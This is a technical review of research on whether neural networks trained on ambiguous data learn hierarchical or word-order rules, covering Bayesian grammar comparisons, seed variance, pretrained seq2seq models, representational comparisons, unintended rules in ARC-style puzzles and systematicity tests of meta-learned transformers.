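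The grammars generate sentence types, which are sequences of word categories. "The walrus sings", for example, has the type "determiner, singular noun, singular intransitive verb". A rule in a context-free grammar can split a phrase into two smaller ones, such as a singular sentence into a singular subject and a singular verb phrase. The subject can contain any number of further nouns without affecting the verb, so the grammar follows AGREE-SUBJECT.

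A regular grammar generates a sentence from left to right. Each rule produces one word category and specifies the next state, which is the grammar's only record of what came before. For the grammar to follow AGREE-RECENT, the state has to record whether the last noun was singular or plural. It also has to record whether that noun was in the subject or the object, because different words can follow in each position. The regular grammar therefore needs separate copies of rules that a context-free grammar can state once, as rules for a noun phrase, and use in both positions.

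Ahuja and colleagues built a small and a large pair. The large grammars allow relative clauses, while the small ones allow only prepositional phrases.

| Grammar | Sentence types | Phrase labels or states | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small context-free | 18 | 15 | 21 |
| Small regular | 18 | 14 | 22 |
| Large context-free | 180 | 25 | 38 |
| Large regular | 180 | 41 | 63 |

The small grammars are the same size when labels and rules are counted together. Using phrases makes a grammar smaller only when it has many sentence types to describe.

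The two grammars in each pair share two thirds of their sentence types, 12 for the small grammars and 120 for the large ones. These shared types fit both AGREE-SUBJECT and AGREE-RECENT, so Ahuja and colleagues used them for training. They built the test sets from the types that only one grammar in a pair could generate.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The prior multiplies the probabilities of all the choices that go into writing a grammar:

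$$p(G) = p(N) \prod_{k=1}^{N} \Bigl( p(m_k)\, p(\theta_k) \prod_{j=1}^{m_k} p(r_{kj}) \Bigr).$$

$N$ is the number of labels or states, $m_k$ is the number of rules for the $k$-th one, $\theta_k$ is the probabilities of those rules, and $r_{kj}$ is what the $j$-th rule produces. $N$ and $m_k$ each take the value $n$ with probability $0.5^n$, so every extra label and every extra rule halves the prior. The large regular grammar has 41 more labels and rules in total than the large context-free one, which lowers its prior by a factor of $2^{41}$, or about two trillion. Its individual rules are also less probable, partly because each has more possible next states.

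Ahuja and colleagues fitted the grammar's rule probabilities to the sentence types in the training set. They then calculated the likelihood by multiplying the probabilities that the grammar gave to those types.

They added two extreme grammars for comparison. The flat grammar lists the training types and generates nothing else. The one-state grammar lets any word category follow any other. The values below are natural logarithms, and higher (less negative) is better.

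| Grammar | 120 types: prior | 120 types: likelihood | 120 types: posterior | 12 types: prior | 12 types: likelihood | 12 types: posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | −4567 | −574 | −5141 | −281 | −30 | −311 |
| Regular | −619 | −616 | −1235 | −190 | −30 | −220 |
| Context-free | −367 | −639 | **−1006** | −169 | −34 | −203 |
| One-state | −58 | −2297 | −2355 | −51 | −121 | **−172** |

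The flat grammar gives each of the 120 types a probability of 1/120, so its log-likelihood is 120 × ln(1/120), or about −574. No grammar can fit the data better, but a list of 120 types is long, so its prior is very low. The one-state grammar is short, so its prior is high, but it fits the data poorly.

On 120 types, the context-free grammar has the highest posterior. Its lead of 229 in log posterior over the regular grammar corresponds to odds of about $10^{99}$ to 1. It fits the data slightly worse than the regular grammar, so its entire advantage comes from its smaller size. On 12 types, it still has a higher posterior than the regular grammar, but the one-state grammar ranks above both. With so few types, including any agreement rule lowers a grammar's prior by more than it raises the likelihood.

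### What the transformers did

Ahuja and colleagues then trained transformers as language models on 50,000 sentences from each set. The networks trained on the set with 120 types assigned higher probability to test sentences that followed AGREE-SUBJECT than to those that followed AGREE-RECENT, and their main-verb accuracy was close to 100%. Those trained on the set with 12 types assigned about equal probability to both kinds of sentence and chose the correct main verb about half the time. The networks therefore generalised hierarchically only when trained on the set for which the hierarchical grammar had the highest posterior.

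This gives the hypothesis some support, but from only two data points. Only the larger set contains relative clauses, so which grammar scores best is not the only difference between the two sets.

The match depends on the networks' depth. On the 12 types, two-layer transformers had a main-verb accuracy near zero, as AGREE-RECENT predicts, while networks deeper than four layers had no preference. The posteriors are the same at every depth, and the regular grammar ranked third out of four, so comparing grammars alone can't explain why the shallow networks followed AGREE-RECENT.

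The deeper networks' lack of preference doesn't mean that they resembled the one-state grammar, either. That grammar allows a sentence to begin with three determiners in a row, and a transformer trained on 50,000 well-formed sentences almost certainly learns that this doesn't happen. The flat grammar, which had the lowest posterior, is also consistent with the 50% result, because a network that had memorised the 12 types would have no basis for choosing a verb in a new one.

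### How far the comparison depends on its set-up

The ranking held across all 49 combinations that Ahuja and colleagues tried for the prior's penalties on extra labels and extra rules. In each, the large context-free grammar ranked above the large regular one, and the small context-free grammar ranked below the one-state grammar.

The size of the lead is less certain, because it depends on how compactly each grammar is written. An automatic search that merged redundant labels improved the large context-free grammar only from −1006 to −984, but improved the regular one from −1235 to −1051, shrinking the gap from 229 to 67. A gap of 67 still means enormous odds in favour of the context-free grammar, but over two thirds of the original gap came from redundancy in the regular grammar. The search accepts only merges that immediately raise the posterior, so it could miss a better grammar of either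 kind.

Merging also changed the ranking of the grammars on the 12 types. The context-free grammar rose to −155 and the regular one to −159, both above the one-state grammar. But the merged context-free grammar generated sentences that broke AGREE-SUBJECT as well as ones that followed it, so enforcing the hierarchical rule still gave no net benefit.

The result depends more seriously on the likelihood, which counts each sentence type once. Ahuja and colleagues say they do this to model abstract structure rather than frequency. A language-modelling loss, however, counts every sentence, and 50,000 sentences from 120 types means about 417 of each. The regular grammar's fit is better by 23 each time the set is counted, while its prior is worse by 252, so counting each type 11 times would be about enough to put it ahead. At 417 times, the flat grammar would easily beat both, and an ideal learner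 would memorise the list.

Counting each sentence type once may still be the better model of how a transformer learns, if another example of a type teaches the network little after it has seen many. The conclusion depends on this assumption.

### From single sentences to pairs

Ahuja and colleagues describe their finding as a correlation between the posteriors and the networks' behaviour. They do not claim that a transformer contains anything like the winning grammar. They also leave pairs of sentences to future work, because describing a statement and its question would require a grammar that generates the two together. The comparison therefore does not cover question formation, tense reinflection or seq2seq training.

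Extending the argument to reinflection requires another step. The verbs a language model has to predict in simple agreement all show agreement, but reinflection inputs are in the past tense, where "swam" goes with any subject. Predicting such inputs could reward a network for representing "my zebra by the yaks" as a phrase, but not for representing the phrase as singular. The network would then have to reuse that phrase to choose a verb that agrees with it in the output. That is plausible, though no comparison of grammars has tested it.

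Networks trained with prefix language modelling never predicted the input, but they did as well as language models on passivisation. Predicting the input therefore can't be the only way to learn the hierarchical rule.

### When the shortest rule is the shortcut

Simplicity can also favour the wrong rule. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, consider a learner that chooses the shortest rule that fits all its training data. This is closely related to the Bayesian comparison, because a rule's length in bits can stand for the negative logarithm of its prior. If a rule of length $\ell$ fits $n$ independent training examples perfectly, then, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, its error rate on new examples from the same distribution is at most

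$$\frac{\ell \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

For a rule of 100 bits and 50,000 examples, with $\delta$ at 0.01, the error limit is about 0.15%. The guarantee applies to any rule that fits the training data, intended or not, and is tighter for shorter rules. But it covers only new examples drawn from the same distribution as the training data.

Yang and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that fits the training data and is shorter than the intended rule. In one of their examples, a learner sees every string of zeros and ones up to four characters long and must accept only those that consist of a block of zeros followed by an equally long block of ones. Only "01" and "0011" qualify. A list of those two strings can be shorter than the intended rule and classifies every training example correctly, but it wrongly rejects "000111".

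They also planted shortcuts in the training data of transformers that learned to evaluate expressions like add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit at each step, which gives 7 here. One network was trained to predict the whole written-out computation token by token, with everything so far in view. Another was given only the subproblem it was solving. In one version of the training data, a value from deep inside the computation always equalled the final answer. The network with the full view scored 100% on new examples of the same kind. When that value no longer matched the answer, the network output the planted value 92.7% of the time and the right answer 7.0% of the time. Across six such designs, it followed the shortcut in 69.7% to 99.3% of cases, while the network with the restricted view was correct in 86.0% to 99.7%.

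Predicting a long sequence token by token evidently doesn't stop a network from learning shortcuts. The researchers did not measure the length of any rule inside a network, so the experiment does not show that the network learned the planted rule because that rule was short. Another possible explanation is that a signal that is easy to copy is quick to learn.

The same principle supports different conclusions about different data. AGREE-FIRST probably does not fit the training set for simple agreement, but it fits the reinflection data if the nouns in each present-tense example all match in number. An even shorter rule, which chooses singular or plural once for the whole sentence, also fits the reinflection data under that condition. Ahuja and colleagues included neither rule in the four grammars they compared, and a high posterior means only that a grammar was more probable than the others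 in the comparison.

### Which sentences the network trains on

The contrast between 12 and 120 sentence types suggests that variety in the data matters as much as the objective. Qin and colleagues used only the language-modelling objective and varied the sentences, separating the number of structures in the data from the kinds of structures.

They distinguish right-branching sentences from centre-embedded ones. In "my walrus does move the dogs that do wait", the relative clause comes at the end, and each auxiliary stays close to its noun. "Does" directly follows "walrus", and only "that" stands between "dogs" and "do". A network can predict such sentences fairly well from neighbouring words. In "my walrus who doesn't sing does move", the relative clause interrupts the main one, so the network has to connect "does" to a noun several words back. As the interruptions get longer and more varied,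 neighbouring words become less useful and a representation with phrases becomes more useful. This is the same kind of argument as in the grammar comparison, applied to particular sentences.

The effect is clearest with copied statements, because they never show how to form a question from a centre-embedded sentence. When 99% of them were right-branching and 1% were centre-embedded, the networks consistently learned MOVE-FIRST and scored 0% on the generalisation set. When all of them were right-branching, the networks did not learn MOVE-FIRST and scored near 25%, as if they were guessing among the four auxiliaries. So the networks needed only a few centre-embedded statements to learn a general rule, but many more to learn the hierarchical one.

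The number of different structures had a separate effect. Qin and colleagues found that as data favouring MOVE-MAIN became more diverse, networks went from memorising it, through unstable training, to learning a general rule. The same progression appeared with data that favoured MOVE-FIRST. Diversity therefore makes a network more likely to learn a general rule, and the kind of sentence influences which rule it learns. Memorisation could also explain the behaviour of the networks that Ahuja and colleagues trained on 12 types, without appealing to which grammar is simplest.

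Qin and colleagues object that the Bayesian account doesn't explain why networks learn the hierarchical rule late or why only some runs learn it. A lack of data is unlikely to explain the delay. If the 120 types are equally common, a network would see all of them within about 640 sentences on average, or 80 training steps, yet Ahuja and colleagues observed late generalisation on every task. The account also doesn't explain why runs differ, because an ideal learner given the same data would always reach the same posterior. When Qin and colleagues trained question-formation networks on the original data, every run first fell to 0% accuracy on the generalisation set, as MOVE-FIRST predicts, and the runs diverged only afterwards.

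A defender of the account could reply that simplicity determines which solution is best, while training details determine whether and when a network reaches it. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the account less useful for predicting what any particular network will do.

### Averages that describe no network

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation with 80 seeds for each setting. They trained language models on question formation for 600,000 steps, twice as long as in the earlier experiments, and varied the share of copied statements that were centre-embedded.

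When 10% of the copied statements were centre-embedded, mean accuracy on the generalisation set jumped from near 0% to about 80%. But individual networks scored either 0% or between 80% and 100%. Raising the share made MOVE-MAIN more common, but some networks still scored near 0% even when all the copied statements were centre-embedded.

The distribution of accuracy across networks depended on their depth. With 90% centre-embedded statements, three-layer networks formed a single group around 70%, and few reached 100%. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, while some scored 0%. An average of 70% would therefore describe a typical three-layer network but no six-layer network in either group. Zhao and colleagues also found two peaks in the loss, which varies continuously, so the split isn't an artefact of scoring each answer as right or wrong.

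This changes how to read averages over five seeds. If 75% of language models trained in some way would learn the hierarchical rule, a set of five seeds would still include three or fewer successes more than a third of the time. Similarly, if 45% of networks trained with another objective would learn it, all five seeds would fail about one time in 20. For seq2seq on English questions, a 45% success rate is unlikely because networks also failed repeatedly at other settings, but five failures at one setting would not have been enough to rule it out.

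The same caution applies to the 50% accuracy on 12 sentence types. Networks that each guess would produce that average, but so would an even mix of networks that follow AGREE-SUBJECT and networks that follow AGREE-RECENT. In the second case, each network would have a preference, even though the training method favoured neither rule. A plot with one point per seed would distinguish the two cases.

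### Language models that learned the linear rule

All the results so far come from artificial grammars. In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) trained LSTMs and transformers to predict every next word in transcripts of real speech to American children. The transcripts contain about 8.5 million words, a little below the low end of the 10 to 33 million that, by one estimate, children hear by the age of three. The networks predicted the next word better than a strong baseline that uses only the four preceding words.

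In one experiment, LSTMs and transformers ranked six possible questions for each statement. For "The dog who has seen a boy did try", the correct question was "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?" Both kinds of network most often preferred questions like "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", which copy the first auxiliary to the front and delete the main one. Only one of the six forms was chosen less often than the correct one. Two of the six could be produced by rules that refer only to sentence structure, so random choice would have picked one of them a third of the time. The LSTMs did so 26% of the time and the transformers 27%.

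A second experiment used a task closer to question formation in the other studies. The networks were trained to predict the next word in 10,870 pairs of statements and questions from the transcripts, with each pair written as a single sequence. They almost always chose the correct first word for ordinary held-out questions. On sentences where the two rules give different results, they followed the linear rule more often than the hierarchical one. Training first on the whole collection of transcripts made the LSTMs follow the hierarchical rule slightly more often and the transformers less often.

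No single word-order rule explained all the errors. For some pairs of auxiliaries, the networks usually chose the first. For others, they usually chose the same word wherever it stood, and for still others they chose an auxiliary that was not in the statement. Yedetore and colleagues note that research on this topic rarely considers rules tied to particular words. In an agreement test, the equivalent would be a network that handles "zebra" correctly but not "newt". An average over all nouns could hide this difference.

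These results are direct evidence that a language-modelling objective is not enough to produce the hierarchical rule. They also distinguish networks from ideal learners, which Perfors and colleagues had argued could infer phrase structure from speech to children. The data may be the main reason. Sentences in these transcripts average five words, which leaves little room for a clause inside the subject, the kind of sentence that led networks to the hierarchical rule in Qin and colleagues' experiments. Yet speech to children does not always lead to the linear rule. Ahuja and colleagues report that Aaron Mueller and Tal Linzen found that encoder-decoder transformers acquired a hierarchical bias from pretraining on such speech, and needed far less data than when pretrained on Wikipedia.

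Yedetore and colleagues conclude that people probably have stronger biases than these networks, or learn from something besides words. Their transcripts leave out intonation, what the child can see, what the sentences mean, and the social setting, any of which could give clues to structure.

The researchers also describe good performance on their tests as necessary for humanlike learning but not sufficient, and recommend examining the internals of any network that succeeds. In the ranking experiment, for example, a network could have passed by relating the first word of a question to the last auxiliary of the statement. They saw no need to exclude this rule because their networks failed anyway. If the networks had passed, the researchers would have faced the same problem that AGREE-FIRST poses for reinflection.

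### What to expect before a test

Test items on which two rules agree don't change the odds between those rules, so the prior odds matter a great deal. The best guide to the prior odds is how networks with similar data, depth, training length and objective have behaved on tests where the rules give different answers.

The evidence suggests that a language model trained for long enough on varied sentences is fairly likely to learn the hierarchical rule, but this is far from certain, because some seeds learn the linear rule under the same conditions. The hierarchical rule should be much less likely if the model is trained on few sentence types, mostly right-branching sentences or short transcripts. Seq2seq networks trained from scratch have mostly followed word-order rules on questions, passives and reinflection, and the simplicity argument may explain why. It is therefore reasonable to start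 by doubting that a seq2seq network has learned AGREE-SUBJECT.

The next table shows the difference this makes, again with invented percentages. Each network then scores near 100% on main-verb accuracy, which rules out AGREE-RECENT.

| Network | Rule | Before the test | After the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | AGREE-SUBJECT | 60% | 86% |
| | AGREE-RECENT | 30% | 0% |
| | AGREE-FIRST | 10% | 14% |
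| Seq2seq | AGREE-SUBJECT | 10% | 33% |
| | AGREE-RECENT | 70% | 0% |
| | AGREE-FIRST | 20% | 67% |

The same score makes AGREE-SUBJECT very likely for one network and leaves its probability at one in three for the other. These probabilities depend on the ratio between the shares given to AGREE-SUBJECT and AGREE-FIRST, not on the share given to AGREE-RECENT. That ratio is the least certain part of the table. Main-verb accuracy can't show how often reinflection networks follow AGREE-FIRST, so the figures for the language model have to come from other tasks, such as question formation and the all-verb scores for simple agreement. There are no comparable agreement results for seq2seq networks.

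## Do equal scores hide different internals or unintended rules elsewhere?

The doubts about seq2seq networks are based on networks trained from scratch. Mueller and colleagues showed in 2022 that seq2seq networks can learn the hierarchical rule if they are first trained on ordinary text. The networks in their comparison look alike on one measure but differ on another, as do those in several later comparisons on quite different tasks.

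### Seq2seq networks that already know some English

Mueller and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained encoder-decoder transformers, meaning they continued training them on a new task. T5 and BART had been pretrained on English text, and mT5 and mBART on text in many languages. T5 and mT5 had learned by filling in missing stretches of text, and BART and mBART by reconstructing whole damaged passages. The fine-tuning data were again consistent with both the intended rule and an unintended one.

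Every network, pretrained or not, got the complete output right on at least 93% of in-distribution examples. The table shows how often each network moved the correct auxiliary or object on the generalisation set.

| Network | Pretrained | English questions | German questions | English passives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | no | 11% | 33% | 5% |
| Transformer | no | 7% | 5% | 4% |
| T5 | yes | 87% | – | 100% |
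| mT5 | yes | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| BART | yes | 96% | – | 100% |
| mBART | yes | 59% | 82% | 80% |

The figures for the pretrained networks are averages over the course of fine-tuning. At its best, mBART exceeded 90% on English questions.

The networks trained from scratch had one layer and the pretrained ones had 12, so size could have explained the gap. To check, Mueller and colleagues replaced the pretrained weights with random ones and trained the networks for up to 500 passes through the data. On English questions, none of these networks ever moved the right auxiliary more than 50% of the time, and they produced almost no complete questions correctly. This control is imperfect because networks of that size may need far more data to learn any stable rule from scratch. But Ahuja and colleagues later trained seq2seq transformers of many depths from scratch, and those also failed on questions.

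Pretraining text could also have revealed the intended rule. A statement with a relative clause on its subject, next to the matching question, would show which auxiliary to move. Mueller and colleagues searched 118 million sentences from mT5's English training text and found 13 adjacent pairs of matching statements and questions with two auxiliaries, all of which also fitted MOVE-FIRST. They estimated that mT5's entire training would have included about two pairs that could distinguish the two rules.

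That estimate covers only pairs of statements and questions. Even without its statement, a question such as "Has the company that hasn't paid its taxes closed?" shows what a well-formed question with a relative clause looks like. MOVE-FIRST would produce "Hasn't the company that paid its taxes has closed?", which resembles nothing in normal English. Mueller and colleagues recognise that a network might produce the output most like sentences it has seen. They think this unlikely, partly because the pretrained networks still made grammatical errors, such as copying the main auxiliary to the front without deleting the original.

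mT5's perfect score on moving the object in English passives doesn't show whether it learned a general correspondence between active and passive sentences or a series of operations on phrases. Mueller and colleagues fine-tuned it on English transformations, with German sentences only to copy, then tested it on German transformations. English and German form questions by the same steps, and mT5 nearly always moved the right German auxiliary. German passives need extra steps, including new case endings and moving the main verb to the end. On these, mT5 moved the right noun phrases but otherwise applied the English steps, even inserting the English words "was" and "by". It had evidently learned operations on phrases rather than the general correspondence.

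These results limit what we can conclude about seq2seq training itself. With the same kind of loss and the same ambiguous examples, networks followed either the hierarchical rule or the linear one, depending on what they had learned beforehand. This is compatible with the simplicity argument, because a loss on the output alone may do little to make a network learn to represent phrases, but it doesn't prevent the network from using phrase representations it already has.

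The networks in this comparison differed in more than their objectives. The pretrained ones had learned to restore ordinary text, which resembles language modelling in rewarding predictions about whole sentences, but they had also seen far more language. T5 and mT5 were more consistent than BART and mBART, which might reflect their different pretraining objectives, but Mueller and colleagues decline to draw that conclusion because the networks also differed in training data and settings. The experiment did not include tense reinflection, so it doesn't show whether a pretrained seq2seq network would prefer AGREE-SUBJECT to AGREE-FIRST.

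### Working backwards from behaviour to objective

If objectives lead to different behaviour, it should be possible to work out a network's objective from its answers. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested a version of this with image-processing networks. They used a large collection of human judgments in which people saw three pictures and picked the odd one out. A network can make the same choice by comparing its vectors for the pictures. If $S_{bc}$ is the similarity between pictures $b$ and $c$, the probability of choosing $a$ as the odd one out is

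$$p(a) = \frac{e^{S_{bc}/T}}{e^{S_{ab}/T} + e^{S_{ac}/T} + e^{S_{bc}/T}},$$

where $T$ controls how random the choices are. Suppose that $T$ is 1, that a cat and a dog have a similarity of 2, and that each has a similarity of 1 to a hammer. The network then picks the hammer with a probability of 0.58.

The experiment had four steps:

1. Fit a linear transformation to each network's vectors so that its choices match 4.5 million human judgments as closely as possible, and set $T$ so that the choices are as variable as people's.
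2. Use one of the fitted networks to generate artificial judgments.
3. Starting again from the original vectors, fit every network to these artificial judgments.
4. See which network best predicts further artificial judgments about new pictures.

The network that generated the judgments should predict them best. Among 20 candidates, it did so less than half of the time with around 100,000 judgments, and still less than 80% of the time with 4.2 million. Avitan and Golan then added ten networks and grouped all 30 by training objective. Some had learned from labelled images, some from unlabelled images, and some from images paired with text. With 4.2 million judgments, the best predictor came from the same group as the generating network only 73.7% of the time.

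Avitan and Golan found that a network could predict its own output less well than a competing network did, and that this happened most to networks whose vectors had changed a great deal in the first fitting. For such a network, the fitting procedure has to recover a large transformation from noisy choices while penalising departures from the original vectors. A competing network whose vectors were closer to human judgments from the start needs less adjustment.

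When Avitan and Golan allowed less fitting, the networks became easier to tell apart but predicted human judgments less accurately. So a researcher who simply picks the most accurate method of comparison will tend to pick one that makes different networks look alike. Avitan and Golan recommend using pictures chosen to make the networks disagree, which is the same remedy as testing agreement rules on sentences with two verbs.

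This comparison between objectives is confounded because the networks also differed in architecture and other respects. None of the objectives was seq2seq or language modelling, and the 73.7% does not apply directly to the reinflection networks, whose outputs are scored without adjustment. The result does show that the training objective can remain uncertain even with a large volume of data and accurate predictions on new items.

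### The same final training after different histories

Ahuja and colleagues' two reinflection networks had similar accuracy and very different tree scores, but they also differed in architecture and size. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) kept both constant and trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits. The networks in each pair started with identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on the same mixture of all ten digits, in the same order.

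Mutlu counted a pair as matched once the networks' accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other and both were at least 97%. Of 20 pairs, 16 reached this point within 10,000 training steps. To compare their internals, Mutlu used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two networks arrange the same set of images. It equals 1 when the arrangements are the same apart from rotation and overall scale. The history score averages it over two layers:

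$$H = 1 - \frac{\text{CKA}_{1} + \text{CKA}_{2}}{2}.$$

The matched pairs had an average score of 0.139, and the two networks in a pair gave different answers for 3.06% of the images. The internal difference did not shrink with more training. In a separate run with five pairs, the score rose from 0.153 after 10,000 steps of shared training to 0.190 after 50,000.

The score of 0.139 is hard to interpret because Mutlu reports no baseline for pairs that learned the digits in the same order but saw the individual images in a different sequence. Such pairs would probably differ somewhat too, so part of the score may reflect ordinary variation between training runs rather than task order.

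The 3% disagreement is nearly as large as the networks' error rates allow. Two networks can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their disagreement can't exceed the sum of their error rates. After 10,000 steps, the error rates averaged 1.4% and 1.5%, so the disagreement could be at most 2.9%. It was 2.74%. If Mutlu measured error and disagreement on the same images, the two networks in a pair rarely got the same image wrong.

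For the same reason, two reinflection networks with perfect main-verb accuracy must agree on every main verb, but two that each scored 75% could disagree on up to half of them. Comparing the language model's and the seq2seq network's answers sentence by sentence would be an easy way to look for differences that don't show up in their average scores.

Mutlu also trained new linear classifiers on the networks' frozen vectors. The classifiers for the two histories differed in accuracy by 0.09 percentage points with 500 labelled images per digit and by 0.58 points with 50. The two networks had arranged much the same information differently, and the arrangement mattered slightly when the classifier had few examples. The reinflection probes differed far more, at 99% and 50%, so different arrangements of equally readable information cannot explain that gap.

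Mutlu found the difference by measuring the networks' internals and by comparing their individual predictions on ordinary test images. Both networks in a pair had the same kind of loss throughout and finished on the same task, so the study does not compare objectives. Changing the order of the training data was enough to produce an internal difference, which weakens the case for blaming any such difference on the objective. Networks can differ internally even when all their predictions are identical, as with the lookup table and the shared rule for addition.

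### Asking a model for its rule

Unlike a small reinflection network, a large language model can be prompted to write out the rule behind its answer. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, used this to study ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a transformation, and the solver must apply the same transformation to a new grid. The puzzles test simple concepts such as "inside and outside" or "above and below".

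Beger and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded. In the text version, each grid was a table of digits standing for colours. The models had to give both the finished grid and the rule. The researchers then judged whether each rule was the one the puzzle's designers intended, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong. The next table shows the models' results on text puzzles, with a medium amount of reasoning and access to programming tools. The human results come from an earlier study, in which people solved the puzzles as pictures. The last four columns are shares of the correct grids.

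| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

The model o3 was slightly more accurate than people, but it was far more likely to state an unintended rule. Across the text experiments, about 30% of the rules that fitted the examples were unintended, counting those that came with a wrong grid. The share varied widely and reached 71% for puzzles about which shape lies on top of or beneath others.

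In one of those puzzles, the solver had to find the bottom shape in a pile. Claude instead looked for the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding rectangle. This rule fitted the examples because a partly covered shape has gaps, and it would also have worked on the puzzle's other test grids. It would fail on a similar puzzle where the bottom shape was not the sparsest. AGREE-FIRST similarly fits the reinflection data, where it gives the correct form for every available main verb.

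It is uncertain how far a stated rule reflects what the model did. Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule described the grid that came with it, and for text puzzles it did in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the model. That is good evidence against careless or unrelated explanations. But when the intended and unintended rules lead to the same grid, both describe it equally well, so this check can't show which one the model used. The rules were also unstable across three runs of 48 of the puzzles, with each model's rules receiving the same classification in all three only about 55% of the time.

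Changing the inputs gives independent evidence. Some unintended rules relied on the digits themselves, such as picking the colour with the larger number, so Beger and colleagues replaced the digits with symbols like "?" and "&" in two related sets of puzzles. They then tested a newer model, GPT-5.2. On the easier set, its accuracy fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. They take this as a sign that the model had adapted too closely to the usual digits. Unfamiliar symbols might also make a grid harder to read, which would lower the score even for a model with the right rule.

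Accuracy can also underestimate how often a model finds the intended rule. When the puzzles were pictures, o3 produced the correct grid for only 29.2% of them but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. It often had trouble reading the grid's size or the exact positions of shapes.

A more recent test uses additional inputs instead of asking for a rule. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each and gave them to open-weight models. The most accurate model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right, but every model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24% of the puzzles. The two figures would be equal if, on each puzzle, a model either applied the right rule perfectly or got every grid wrong. Unintended rules that work on some grids could explain the gap, but so could occasional mistakes in applying the right rule. A model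 that knew the rule but made a mistake in 5% of its grids would get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

Mondorf and colleagues also found that, in the models' internal vectors, puzzles clustered mainly by the operation they required, such as recolouring, removing or moving shapes, and less by the concept the designers had in mind. This difference in grouping doesn't show that the models solved any particular puzzle by an unintended rule. Neither study of these puzzles compares training objectives.

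### A seq2seq network and new kinds of rule

The closest parallel to the reinflection case is a seq2seq transformer from Lake and Baroni's *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-Learning Neural Network* (2023). They presented it as an answer to the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John", and that nothing about neural networks guarantees this systematic ability.

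Lake and Baroni's network learned from many small artificial languages. Some words in each language stand for coloured discs and others for operations on them. If "fep" means a red disc and "blicket" means "three times", then "fep blicket" means three red discs. The network reads a set of examples from a new language and must then answer a new query without any change to its weights. It does this very well on languages like those in its training. In a later replication, the transformer answered 95.2% of new queries correctly.

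Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested the original network more widely. They generated 100 different queries from the type of language Lake and Baroni had used in their main evaluation, and tried each with every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 queries, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25.

The network had trouble with a query that, with English words in place of the nonsense ones, reads "red surround blue after blue thrice". "Surround" puts the first colour on both sides of the second, and "after" swaps the order of the two parts, so the answer is three blue discs followed by red, blue, red. The network gave the right answer for 46% of the word assignments, although it handled "blue surround blue after blue thrice", which has the same structure. Its accuracy also depended on the colours,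 falling to 16% when yellow replaced blue and rising to 62% when green did.

New kinds of rule were harder still. Every operation in training produced two to eight discs, and the network could learn to repeat a disc any number of times in that range, though less reliably for higher numbers. It could not learn to repeat a disc nine times or to leave it as a single disc. It failed to reproduce answers to such rules even when those answers were in the examples it was given. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without operations of length four, it could not reliably learn those either, although it had seen shorter and longer ones.

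Goodale and Mascarenhas report only one response from the original authors, an emailed suggestion from Brenden Lake to shuffle the order of the examples. Shuffling raised accuracy on the red and blue query from 46% to 64%. Goodale and Mascarenhas regard this as a further sign of fragility, because the order should not matter.

Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, point out that Lake and Baroni had already accepted part of the criticism. Lake and Baroni wrote in their original paper that the method should succeed only when a new language resembles those in training, so failure on a ninefold repetition is expected. The failures on familiar operations are more damaging. In a particularly clear case, Willkomm and colleagues showed a replicated transformer examples of two operations, one that reverses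 the order of its parts and one that keeps it, then asked for a chain of reverse, keep, reverse. The network got both the inner part and the outer step right 98.8% of the time when they were separate queries, but it never got the whole chain right. About 80% of its answers to the chain were what three reversals would have produced.

The high benchmark score did not reveal this because the benchmark contained few new structures. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, had already found that 179 of the benchmark's 200 test languages used a combination of operations that also occurred in training, with different words and colours. A network could do well by fitting new words into familiar patterns, just as a reinflection network can by relying on the subject's position.

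New inputs revealed all of these failures. Lake and Baroni's human participants never saw the new queries, so the failures don't show that people would do better, though Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would. Nobody in these studies trained a language model on the same languages, so it's also unclear whether another objective would have helped.

One experiment by Willkomm and colleagues comes close to comparing objectives. Their standard training includes an additional loss for reproducing the answers to the examples in the network's input. When they removed this loss, accuracy on new queries fell from 95% to 69%. Training the network to produce parts of its input, as in language modelling, seems to have improved its output, although they trained each version only once. They measured this effect on ordinary benchmark queries, so it is unknown whether the additional loss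 also helps the network learn new kinds of rule.
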